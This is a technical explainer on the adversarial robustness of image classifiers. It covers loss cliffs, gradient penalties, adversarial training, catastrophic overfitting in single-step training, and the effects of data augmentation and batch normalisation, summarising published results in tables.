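Other evidence suggests that steady slopes explain most adversarial examples at very short distances. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with loss-gradient penalties and several kinds of adversarial training, at a range of strengths. They attacked the networks with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness steps. The networks' vulnerability closely tracked their average gradient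 norm, regardless of the training method, and gradient penalties gave much the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training.

A first-order calculation predicts this match. For attacks of small size ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images adds a gradient penalty to the loss of about ε/2 times the gradient norm (in the norm that corresponds to the attack's distance). If cliffs had caused most of the adversarial examples, a small gradient wouldn't have protected the networks, and the results wouldn't have matched. But the perturbations were very small, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which are likely to miss cliffs.

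They also compared the loss gradient at test images with the average slope between each image and its adversarial example, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. The gradient was about half as large as the average slope. That difference is much smaller than in the one-unit example, where the slope goes from 0 to nearly 1,000. Softmax could account for some or all of it, because 1 − p grows as an attack reduces the network's confidence. But the result is an average, so a few of the images could still have cliffs.

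### Flatter on training images, steeper on test images

The penalty protects new images only if the flatness carries over to them, and Woods and colleagues found a case where it didn't. When they trained one network for 400 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 200, its average squared logit derivative fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Accuracy improved from 78.9% to 80.8%, while the BTR ARA dropped from 0.0222 to 0.0214. They call this adversarial overfitting. The network used the rounded ReLU, so kinks in the activation weren't the cause.

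Their explanation is that as the penalty on the training images approaches zero, the classification loss has more influence on the weights. They later adjusted ψ during training to hold the classification loss near a target, which strengthens the penalty when the network starts to overfit. With a target of 1.007, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0% and the attack ARA barely changed, from 0.0125 to 0.0124. This is a better trade-off, but it doesn't show that the gap between training and test gradients closed.

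Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained without a gradient penalty. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. After about 50 epochs, the average norm of the loss gradient kept falling on the training images and no longer depended on image size. On the test images, the norm rose as training continued and was proportional to the square root of the number of input values. An image with 256 pixels per side has 64 times as many values as the original, so by this rule the norm should be eight times as large. The researchers suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had before training.

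Softmax complicates this result too. It shrinks the loss gradient at training images that the network confidently gets right, but not at test images that it confidently gets wrong. The gap that Woods and colleagues report is in the derivatives of the logits, so softmax saturation can't explain it. However, the gap comes from a single comparison.

Neither gap measures how far the flatness extends around a training image or how abruptly it ends. The larger gradients on test images give the attack a slope to follow, so a cliff is less likely to make it fail there. But because the ARA scores come from test images, they are weak evidence about cliffs right beside the training images, where the penalty has flattened the logits most. Looking for those cliffs would require an attack that starts from the training images and doesn't depend on the gradient there.

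## Does adversarial training find the cliffs and remove them?

Adversarial training can remove a cliff, but only if the attack that generates the training images gets past the flat region before it. Training against several steps of PGD usually makes the loss around an image smoother. Training against a single large step takes less compute, but it can create a region of high loss that the step jumps over.

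### Training on the worst point

Ordinary training minimises the loss at each training image. Adversarial training minimises the highest loss within a distance ε of the image, averaged over the training set:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. Woods and colleagues take this min-max formulation from Madry's group.

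Adversarial training suits the problem because it trains on the high-loss point itself. A gradient penalty has no effect on a unit that is off at the image, but that unit is on at the worst point. In the one-unit example, m(x) = 5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.01), with ε = 0.03, the worst point is x = 0.03, where the loss is 15. The derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's bias is about 1,000 there and zero at the image, x = 0. With a learning rate of 0.00001, one training step moves the edge of the cliff from 0.01 to 0.02, and another moves it almost to 0.03.

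The slope beyond the edge is still about 1,000. Training has moved the cliff to the limit of the search, and the objective doesn't reward moving it further. A network could therefore classify everything within ε correctly and still have a cliff just outside.

### What the search can miss

In practice, adversarial training uses PGD or a similar attack to search for the worst point. In the one-unit example, the attack never moves from x = 0, so the adversarial input is the same as the original and training does not remove the cliff.

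Random starts help more when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 than they did with an L2 limit of 0.03. On CIFAR-10, such a start is about 1 unit of L2 distance from the image and crosses an edge 0.01 away in about 30% of attempts, so training would probably find the cliff many times over 100 epochs. A random start is much less likely to land in a small pocket of high loss than beyond an edge, and PGD can also step over the pocket.

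There is good evidence that multi-step adversarial training smooths the parts of the loss surface that gradient-based methods can find. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that this training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around data points. On the resulting networks, a single gradient step is about as effective as an attack with many steps, as you'd expect if the loss is close to linear. But both attacks depend on the gradient, so their similar results don't rule out a cliff that both miss.

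### The 2019 search for loss cliffs

To look for loss cliffs, Woods and colleagues tried two seven-step attacks with an L2 limit, with and without the gradient penalty. Their ε is on the RMSE scale, so ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 is an L2 distance of about 0.55.

The standard attack, called L2, follows the gradient of the loss and rescales each step to a length of ε/7. A variant, called L2,min, checks the network's prediction before each step. It steps to increase the loss if the prediction is right, and back towards the original image if the prediction is wrong. The steps shrink from 7/28 of ε to 1/28, so the attack tends to finish near the class boundary.

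L2,min has a weakness when an image has several neighbours from another class. Because the attack stops near the boundary, training on the isolated image affects only a narrow region around it, and the network can assign the rest to the neighbours' class. Woods and colleagues addressed this by training on batches of half original and half perturbed images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Attack ARA | BTR ARA |
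|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| L2, ε = 0.01 | 87.4% | 0.0107 | 0.0153 |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | 88.6% | 0.0077 | 0.0205 |
| L2,min, ε = 0.1 | 73.8% | 0.0121 | 0.0199 |
| L2,min, ε = 0.1, half-half | 84.4% | 0.0126 | 0.0179 |
| Gradient penalty alone | 68.7% | 0.0151 | 0.0423 |
| Gradient penalty and L2,min, ε = 0.1, half-half | 68.4% | 0.0197 | 0.0450 |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows, which have nearly the same accuracy. Adding the attack raised the attack ARA by 30% and the BTR ARA by 6%, so the attack was finding nearby high-loss points that the penalty had left in place. But it found them by following gradients, so the logits probably weren't exactly flat at most of those images. Replacing the attack with random noise gave a smaller attack ARA.

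The L2 attack with ε = 0.1 raised the BTR ARA but lowered the attack ARA. Woods and colleagues suggest that such large perturbations can make a truck look like a car, a confusion that the BTR ARA doesn't penalise.

The gain didn't carry over to every dataset. On ImageNet, adding half-half L2,min training to the penalty raised the attack ARA from 0.0041 to 0.0053 but lowered accuracy from 45.5% to 42.2%. On objects cropped from COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 object classes, the same addition left the attack ARA at 0.0029 and accuracy unchanged, and lowered the BTR ARA from 0.0278 to 0.0250.

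Woods and colleagues say that adversarial training somewhat alleviates the problem of loss cliffs but doesn't guarantee that a cliff will be corrected. They think it stabilises the direction in which the loss rises fastest, while the penalty stabilises the whole surface. The higher BTR ARAs of the penalised networks fit that view, but they could also be partly due to failed attacks.

### When the worst point jumps

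Adversarial training is harder to optimise than ordinary training, partly because a small change in the weights can move the worst point a long way. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, call the result gradient scattering. They prove that if the ordinary loss is smooth enough, the gradients of the worst-case loss at two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, differ by at most

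A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

where A limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights, and B how fast it changes with the input. The first term vanishes as the two settings get closer. The second doesn't, because the worst points can be up to 2ε apart however similar the weights are.

Their simplest example has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). With ε = 0.6, the worst input is 0.4 when θ is just below zero and 1.6 when it is just above. The derivative with respect to θ therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1.

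The worst-case loss is still continuous in this theory, but at a cliff the loss that PGD finds can jump too. The earlier example of two units that cancel was m(x) = 1015 − 1000·ReLU(x + 1) − 1000·ReLU(0.01 − x). The table shows what happens when the first −1000 changes by 0.1% and PGD starts at x = 0 with a limit of 0.03.

| First output weight | Where PGD ends | Loss there | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
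| −999 | −0.03 | 0.0026 | 14 |
| −1000 | 0 | 0.0067 | 15 |
| −1001 | 0.03 | 16 | 16 |

The true danger hardly changes, but training gets either no useful signal or an enormous one. This makes training erratic, though it could also help, since random changes in the weights will sometimes expose a cliff that PGD had missed.

Liu and colleagues found that a larger ε made it harder for training to leave its starting point, left larger gradients at the end and led to sharper minima over the weights. They propose starting with a small ε, then raising and lowering it in cycles. They report that this gives higher robust accuracy than a fixed ε and makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. Their proof assumes smoothness, which ReLU networks lack because their gradients already jump at the edges of linear regions, but Liu and colleagues argue that the gradients still scatter more as ε grows.

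### Which images have the most influence?

Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, derive a formula for the perturbation that a multi-step attack produces on a ReLU network. They assume that the attack barely changes which units are on, so that the logits stay affine. With two classes, an idealised attack with infinitely many tiny steps then multiplies the input gradient of the loss by about e^A, where

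A = β·p(1 − p)·‖∇m‖²

Here p is the probability of the true class, ∇m is the margin's input gradient, and β is the step size times the number of steps. If β = 1 and ∇m has norm 4, an image with p = 0.5 has A = 4 and a factor of 55. For an image with p = 0.99, the factor is only 1.17.

Adversarial training therefore concentrates on a few images where the network is unsure and the slope is steep. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the weights oscillate along directions set by those images. Rescaling the gradient at every step, as standard L2 and L-infinity attacks do, reduces the imbalance.

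If a confident image beside a cliff has flat logits, A is zero, and the theory predicts that adversarial training affects the slope no more than ordinary training does. The theory assumes that the attack doesn't cross an edge, so it can't describe what happens on the far side of one. Cheng and colleagues report that their formula matches real perturbations on sixteen ReLU networks, which suggests that units switching on or off had little effect on the attack in those networks.

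### Training against a single step

Seven-step PGD adds seven gradient computations per batch, so researchers have long tried to use only one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds δ = ε·sign(∇L) to the input, which raises or lowers each pixel by ε according to the sign of the loss gradient there. If the loss is roughly linear within ε of the input, the result is close to the worst point in that range.

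Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training can reach a low loss on this objective in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no nearby point has a high loss, or it can bend its loss surface so that the single step lands on a point with low loss.

They found the harmless-step solution in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had trained on ImageNet against a single-step attack. The single step produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified when no pixel could change by more than 16/256.

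| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained against a single step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| A random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random step made the attack on the adversarially trained network stronger, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. Perturbations computed on an ordinary Inception v4 fooled the adversarially trained network more often (36.3%) than perturbations computed from its own gradient.

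This isn't quite a loss cliff as defined here, because the loss hadn't become flatter near the images. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average gradient norm of 0.17, against 0.10 in the ordinary network. The gradient was misleading because the loss curved sharply close to the image, and the effect on a one-step test was much the same as at a cliff.

To fix this, they took some of the perturbations from other, fixed networks, so that the network being trained couldn't weaken them by bending its own loss surface. With two variants of this method, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss. The highest error from transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 34.0% and 33.4%. Iterative attacks that used the network's own gradients still succeeded about as often as before.

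### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that single-step adversarial training can work well, and they called its sudden failure "catastrophic overfitting". They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
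|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The single-step runs took about 12 minutes and the seven-step run took 69. All the networks classified clean images well, but a small change in the training procedure determined whether a network was fairly robust or not robust at all.

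The collapse is abrupt. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saved the weights at short intervals. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they are identical, fell from 0.82 to 0. Accuracy under a weak, three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so anyone running only that test would have thought the network was improving.

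### How training builds the trap

A network with one input is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose the margin is

m(x) = 6 − ReLU(x + 1) − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.01) + 2000·ReLU(x − 0.02)

and the attack can move x by up to 0.03 from zero.

| x | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 0.008 | 4.99 | 0.0068 |
| 0.016 | −1.02 | 1.3 |
| 0.02 | −5.02 | 5.0 |
| 0.024 | −1.02 | 1.3 |
| 0.03 | 4.97 | 0.0069 |

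FGSM follows the gentle slope at x = 0 to the right and lands at 0.03, where the network is correct and confident. PGD with steps of 0.008 reaches 0.016, where the network is wrong, and then alternates between 0.016 and 0.024. There is a loss cliff at x = 0 by g, d and h, since the loss gradient there is only 0.0067 and the loss rises by 5.0 within 0.02.

FGSM training can produce this shape simply by lowering the loss at the points it trains on. At an earlier stage, the last unit might have no effect, so that the margin keeps falling all the way to 0.03. The FGSM step lands there, where the loss is high, so training raises the margin at 0.03. It can do this by making the whole slope gentler, which would make the network robust, or by raising the output weight of the last unit, which changes nothing below 0.02. Once the loss at 0.03 is low, the gradients for all the units are close to zero.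 The trough can stay because training never uses the loss at x = 0.02.

Real networks show the same pattern. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes a network that withstands the largest permitted perturbation but not a smaller one. Kim and others called this failure decision boundary distortion in 2021. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) finds that after the collapse, the loss is highest in the middle of the permitted range. It also reports that as the step size grows, training on images with large gradients collapses first.

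Some images show signs of trouble before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds a few "abnormal" adversarial examples at that stage, meaning ones whose loss goes down after the attack step. In the example above, changing the 2000 to 2010 is enough to create one, because the loss at 0.03 becomes 0.0063, which is lower than at zero.

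The trough explains how the collapse can happen, but not why it happens in only some runs. Properties of the data seem to matter. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered the collapse at much smaller values of ε than usual by adding innocuous-looking features to the images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network learns to associate with a particular answer. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), when the network collapses, it almost completely loses the features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible and could each describe part of the same event.

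Pan's explanation is that the training loss is nearly flat between robust and collapsed weights, so it does almost nothing to bring the weights back. Moving in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness.

### Remedies

A random start works by spreading out the points used in training. If the change to one pixel starts at a uniformly random value between −ε and ε, then increases by α and is capped at ε, it ends exactly at ε with probability α/(2ε). With ε = 8/255, that probability is 50% for a step of 8/255, 62.5% for 10/255 and 100% for 16/255, the step size at which Wong and colleagues saw a complete collapse. In the trough example, with a step of 0.03, about one training point in six would land where the network is wrong.

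The random start still fails at larger values of ε, a finding that *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) credits to Andriushchenko and Flammarion. Those two researchers proposed GradAlign, a penalty that encourages the gradients at nearby points to align. It is effective but takes a lot of computation. De Jorge and colleagues instead use stronger noise before the step and don't clip the result back to the permitted range. They report that this method, N-FGSM, avoids the collapse at large ε and takes no more computation than other single-step methods.

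Other remedies change the step itself. Kim and others search for a suitable step size for each image, so that training also covers the middle of the range. *SORA* (2026) reviews these methods, including one that sets the step size by reinforcement learning and another that ignores pixels with negligible gradients. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a blunter solution, switching to PGD when the collapse begins and returning to FGSM once the network recovers.

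To recover from sudden collapses, Pan's method keeps a running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow them. If accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the average. It also penalises differences between the logits of the clean and the perturbed image. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, compared with none of the four runs that used it.

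The timing of the reset matters a lot. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, but a threshold of 10 gave 7.9% because it triggered the reset an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are weak evidence, since they are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also can't work for plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights.

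### How robust are the best networks now?

Pan compares about 20 fast methods on CIFAR-10, all with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for some of these methods, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% |
| FGSM with a step size for each image (Kim and others) | 38.3 ± 1.6% |
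| FGSM with a random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% |
| N-FGSM with a penalty on abnormal examples | 47.4 ± 0.2% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% |
| LIET (2025) | 50.0 ± 0.2% |
| Pan's method with the reset | 50.5 ± 0.2% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the comparison uses the weights from each run that did best on held-out images, and those weights usually come from before the collapse. The best single-step method now matches multi-step training with averaged weights, in about half the time. These figures are for one fairly small network, and larger networks trained on more data can do better. Pan co-wrote both LIET and the benchmark that supplies the other methods' scores, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

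About half of the test images therefore still have an adversarial example within 8/255, even with the best of these methods. On Pan's networks, the gradient-based Auto-PGD attacks found nearly all of the adversarial examples that the full AutoAttack suite found. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, added almost none. If many of the images that Auto-PGD failed to break were beside wide cliffs with flat logits, Square Attack should have broken some of them, but both attacks could still have missed narrow cliffs.

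## Do data augmentation and batch normalisation help?

Data augmentation and batch normalisation can each expose some loss cliffs during training, but neither rules them out, and batch normalisation may make some cliffs easier to form. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images, such as crops and mirror images. Batch normalisation rescales the number going into each hidden unit, using its mean and spread over the current batch of images. Woods and colleagues write that noise from both "should help" with loss cliffs, but they report no experiment that tests this.

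### What the baseline network shows

Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ResNet-44 with an attack ARA of 0.0013, already used both data augmentation and batch normalisation. During training, they extended each image by four reflected pixels on every side, took a random 32 × 32 crop, and mirrored it half the time. That gives 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible versions of each image, or 8.1 million for the whole training set. They don't list batch normalisation in their training recipe, but the pre-activation ResNet design they used normally applies it before each ReLU, and their remark about its noise would make little sense otherwise.

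An attack can reduce the network's accuracy from 92.2% to chance by changing images by an RMSE of only about 0.003, or an L2 distance of about 0.18. A later code release, listed as *adversarial-explanations-cifar* on Ecosyste.ms, includes a retrained version with 93.84% accuracy and the same attack ARA. The retrained network's final training loss was 0.0075, equivalent to a probability of about 99% for the true class, so softmax probably flattens the loss at most of its training images.

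Baseline networks on other datasets also had low scores, despite augmentation that was sometimes much heavier.

| Dataset | Augmentation | Attack ARA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Crops, mirroring | 0.0013 |
| ImageNet | Resizing, crops, mirroring | 0.0004 |
| COCO objects | Resizing, crops, mirroring | 0.0003 |
| Chest X-rays | Shearing, rotation, scaling, random black or white squares | 0.00057 |

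The scores aren't comparable between datasets, but each one shows that standard training with augmentation can leave a network very easy to attack. Augmentation and batch normalisation may still help, since Woods and colleagues trained no matching networks without them, and those might have scored even lower. A proper test would compare four networks, trained with both, with each alone, and with neither. It would also measure the logits between each image and its nearest adversarial example, because a low ARA can come from a steady slope as well as a cliff.

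### Where the augmented copies land

The augmented copies are much further from the original image than the adversarial examples are. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, shifting a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel moves it an L2 distance of about 2.8, roughly 16 times the distance at which the baseline network's accuracy falls to chance. Training on the shifted copy fixes the network's answer at that copy, but not at the points between it and the original.

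The 161 altered copies of an image also differ from it in at most 161 independent directions, out of 3,072. In the image version of the one-unit example, the margin is 5 − 1000·ReLU(u·(x − x₀) − 0.01). If u is perpendicular to the lines from x₀ to all the copies, each copy has a margin of 5, just like x₀, and training on them has no effect on the cliff. At least 2,911 independent directions for u meet this condition.

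If u is a random direction instead, augmentation works well against this cliff. A shift of length 2.8 typically moves the image about 0.05 along u, and about four in ten augmented copies land past the edge at 0.01. The margin at 0.05 is −35, so training would quickly reduce the slope or move the edge away.

Augmented copies are less likely to land in a narrow trough. If the loss were high only between 0.01 and 0.03 along u, about one copy in seven would land there. If the high-loss region were a pocket bounded in the same way along five independent directions, fewer than one copy in 10,000 would. Other training images and their copies might still land in the pocket, but a small pocket could easily contain none of them.

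No finite number of augmented copies can rule out cliffs for every ReLU network that fits them. There is a gap between x₀ and the next training point, measured along any direction u, and a steeper version of the earlier three units, with output weights −1000, 2000 and −1000, can put a trough inside that gap. Training is unlikely to produce this exact network, even though it fits the augmented data.

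### How many copies would a guarantee need?

Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, answer this for linear classifiers, whose decision boundary is a hyperplane. Their "margin" is the distance from that boundary to the nearest original training point, which we call the boundary distance to avoid confusion with the logit margin m. They assume that some hyperplane separates the two classes, and that training may return any hyperplane that classifies every original and augmented point correctly. They then ask how small the boundary distance can be in the worst case.

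In d dimensions, the worst case is zero unless there are at least d + 1 augmented points. For CIFAR-10-sized inputs, that is 3,073 points for the whole dataset, far fewer than the 8.1 million versions that crops and mirroring provide. But this minimum is enough if someone places the points perfectly, which requires knowing the best boundary in advance.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose three augmented points lie on the best boundary line, labelled cat, dog and cat in that order, and points on a boundary count as correct for either class. Any line that separates the cats from the dog must then pass through all three points, so it must be the best boundary itself. Crops and mirror images do not constrain the boundary in this way.

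Ordinary augmentation keeps each copy fairly close to its original. For any limit r on that distance, Rajput and colleagues construct a dataset in which a class needs at least as many copies as it has original points. They put the points of one class on a steep parabola, so that the tangent at each point stays more than r away from all the others. If one point has no copy, its tangent is a valid boundary, and the distance from the point to that boundary is zero.

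Random copies give a much weaker guarantee in high dimensions. If every copy is a random step of length r from its original, and there are M copies in total, the worst-case boundary distance is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

r · √((2 ln M + 2 ln(1/δ))/d)

With 200 random copies of each of 50,000 images, M is 10 million. For d = 3,072 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about 12% of r. Raising the limit to half of r would take more than 10¹⁶⁴ copies in total.

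Longer steps avoid this problem. Let γ* be the largest boundary distance that any linear classifier can achieve. One of the theorems shows that, with 10 million copies, steps of up to about 9.8γ* almost certainly keep the classes separable. Rajput and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen step length, polynomially many copies are enough to guarantee a fixed fraction of γ*. Much longer steps, of order √d times γ*, can mix the two classes so that no hyperplane separates them.

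The analysis extends to "respectful" classifiers, which give the same label throughout each small convex hull of training points (the smallest convex set that contains the points). A ReLU network with a trough between two neighbouring cats isn't respectful, so the guarantee doesn't cover the networks that matter most here. However, the theorems are about the worst classifier that fits the data, and real training usually produces a better one.

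### Adding copies where the network is wrong

Augmentation helps more when combined with a search for high-loss points. Rebuffi and others reported in 2021 that augmentation and generated images can improve adversarial training. More images give the search more starting points, though the logits may still be flat at some of them.

Woods and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They attacked CIFAR-10 training images until a wrong class led every other class by 50 percentage points. Two people judged whether each altered image still belonged to its original class. The researchers added the images marked "unchanged" to the training set and retrained a double-width ResNet-44 from scratch.

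| Added images | Clean accuracy | Attack ARA | BTR ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 0.0129 | 0.0286 |
| 448 | 82.7% | 0.0128 | 0.0285 |
| 1,331 | 82.6% | 0.0133 | 0.0296 |

Adding the 1,331 images enlarged the training set by only 2.7% but raised both scores by about 3%. The gain is small but larger than the usual variation between runs. It also depends on uncertain labels, because the two people agreed on only 72 of the 106 images they both judged.

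The effect was larger on chest X-rays, which had just 199 training images. Adding 46 "unchanged" images raised the attack ARA from 0.00057 to 0.00095. When Woods and colleagues instead chose 46 altered images without regard to the human judgement, the score was only 0.00049, so correct labels seem to matter. All three figures are imprecise because the test set had only 48 images.

### How batch normalisation moves the edges

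Let w·x be the weighted sum of a hidden unit's inputs. Batch normalisation replaces it with

z = γ(w·x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of w·x over the batch, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns. (This γ has nothing to do with the γ* above.) With γ = 1 and β = 0, the unit switches on where w·x passes μ. A different batch has a different μ, so the edge of the linear region moves, even though the weights and the image are the same.

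That movement can expose a cliff. Suppose the edge is on average 0.01 from a training image, and the images have a standard deviation of 0.25 in the direction perpendicular to the edge. Woods and colleagues used 128 images per GPU, and the mean of 128 random images has a standard deviation of 0.25/√128, or 0.022. In about a third of batches, the edge therefore moves past the image and the unit turns on there. The classification loss and the gradient penalty then both act on the unit at that image, where it would otherwise be off and unaffected by either.

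The movement can also expose two units that cancel at an image, by turning one of them off.

The noise from batch normalisation has an advantage over random pixel noise, which rarely moves an image far in the one direction that crosses the edge. It moves the edge itself in that direction, however many dimensions the image has.

Convolutional layers have less of this noise because they compute each mean over many positions as well as many images. With 1,024 positions in each of 128 images, each mean covers 131,072 values. If these were independent, the edge in the example would move by only about 0.0007 and would almost never cross a gap of 0.01. Values from the same image are correlated, so the true movement should be between 0.0007 and 0.022.

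*Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) argues that the movement increases the distance between training images and the decision boundary. This is plausible, since a network has a higher training loss if its boundary often jumps across an image. But the pressure to move an edge away fades once the edge is several times 0.022 from the image, so a cliff beyond that distance can remain.

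The noise also stops when training ends. The network then uses fixed values of μ and σ, computed from all the training data or from a running average. This makes its predictions repeatable, but the fixed network isn't identical to any of the networks used in training, so good results on noisy batches don't guarantee that it behaves well at every nearby point.

### Are edges near the images good or bad?

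Balestriero and Baraniuk also prove that, for given weights, batch normalisation puts the edges as close to the data as possible. In a single layer, the squared distance from an input x to a unit's edge is (w·x − μ)²/‖w‖². The average of this squared distance over the data is smallest when μ is the mean of w·x, which is the value batch normalisation uses. Each edge in the layer therefore passes through the average input. They also show that moving an edge closer to an input of a deeper layer moves it closer to the image that produced that input.

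Their proof takes γ = 1 and β = 0 because they showed that later weights can absorb γ, and found in experiments that fixing β at zero made a negligible difference to performance. In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) study how normalisation during training changes the linear regions locally.

The effect on the number of nearby edges can be large. Suppose the first layer has 1,000 units, and the images are normally distributed with a spread of 0.25 in each unit's direction. If every edge passes through the average image, the expected number of edges within 0.01 of an image is about 32. If each edge were instead a distance of 1 from the average image, the expected number would be about 0.01. More nearby edges make the flat radius smaller, so the method of Croce and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee.

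But edges close to the data also help training correct steep slopes. With β = 0, a unit's average z over a batch is zero, so the unit is on for at least one image unless all its z values in the batch are equal. The slope beyond each edge therefore affects the loss on some images, and training can correct it. Without normalisation, a unit could stay off for the entire training set.

This doesn't eliminate troughs. The three units described earlier can each be on for many images while their slopes cancel everywhere outside the trough. Every unit then receives training, but no image shows their combined effect inside the trough.

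A drawback of dividing by σ is that, with γ = 1, a unit is steeper the closer its edge is to the data on average. The slope of an active unit is ‖w‖/σ, and the root-mean-square distance from the batch to its edge is σ/‖w‖, so their product is always 1.

Suppose a unit responds to a faint pattern of pixels along which the images vary by only 0.001. Its slope is then 1,000, the same as in the one-unit example, and its edge is typically 0.001 from an image. Weight decay can't reduce this slope by shrinking w, because σ shrinks in the same proportion. Reducing γ or the unit's output weight would still make the logits less steep, and training often favours this because many images are on the steep side of the edge.

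### Does removing it make networks more robust?

Galloway and others reported in 2019 that batch normalisation makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and Benz and others came to a similar conclusion in 2021. Wang and others reported in 2022 that removing it can improve adversarial training. One possible reason for the vulnerability is the steep response to faint patterns, which an attacker can change without visibly altering the image.

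These findings concern success under attack, so they don't show that batch normalisation creates cliffs. A unit that is steep at the image gives PGD a clear direction, whereas a cliff is flat at the image. Removing batch normalisation also changes how fast a network learns and which learning rates work, so a fair comparison should use separately tuned networks with matching clean accuracy.

Batch normalisation doesn't prevent a network from becoming much more robust. Woods and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network has the same basic architecture as their baseline and about 15 times its attack ARA, though much lower clean accuracy. We can't tell from this comparison whether the network would have done even better without batch normalisation, but the other changes outweighed any harm it did.

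### The derivative of ReLU at zero

Batch normalisation can also stabilise training against a numerical problem at the kink of a ReLU, and this effect is easy to mistake for protection against cliffs. The problem comes from the value software uses for ReLU's derivative at exactly zero, usually 0. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, tested whether this value matters.

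In theory, the choice of ReLU's derivative at zero shouldn't matter, since a unit's z has practically no chance of being exactly zero. In a test of this, two identical networks were trained on the same MNIST batches, one with the derivative at zero set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. Their weights stayed exactly the same until the 65th update, when some unit's z came out as exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic and the weights suddenly diverged. With 64-bit arithmetic, the divergence disappeared.

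They then drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a network with 256 units in each hidden layer, and computed the weight gradients with both choices over all of MNIST.

| Precision | Weight settings with at least one affected batch | Share of all batches affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32-bit | 40% | 0.0002% |
| 64-bit | 0% | 0% |

The choice affects few batches, but in 32-bit arithmetic the median difference in their gradients was 25 times the size of the gradient computed with a derivative of 0.

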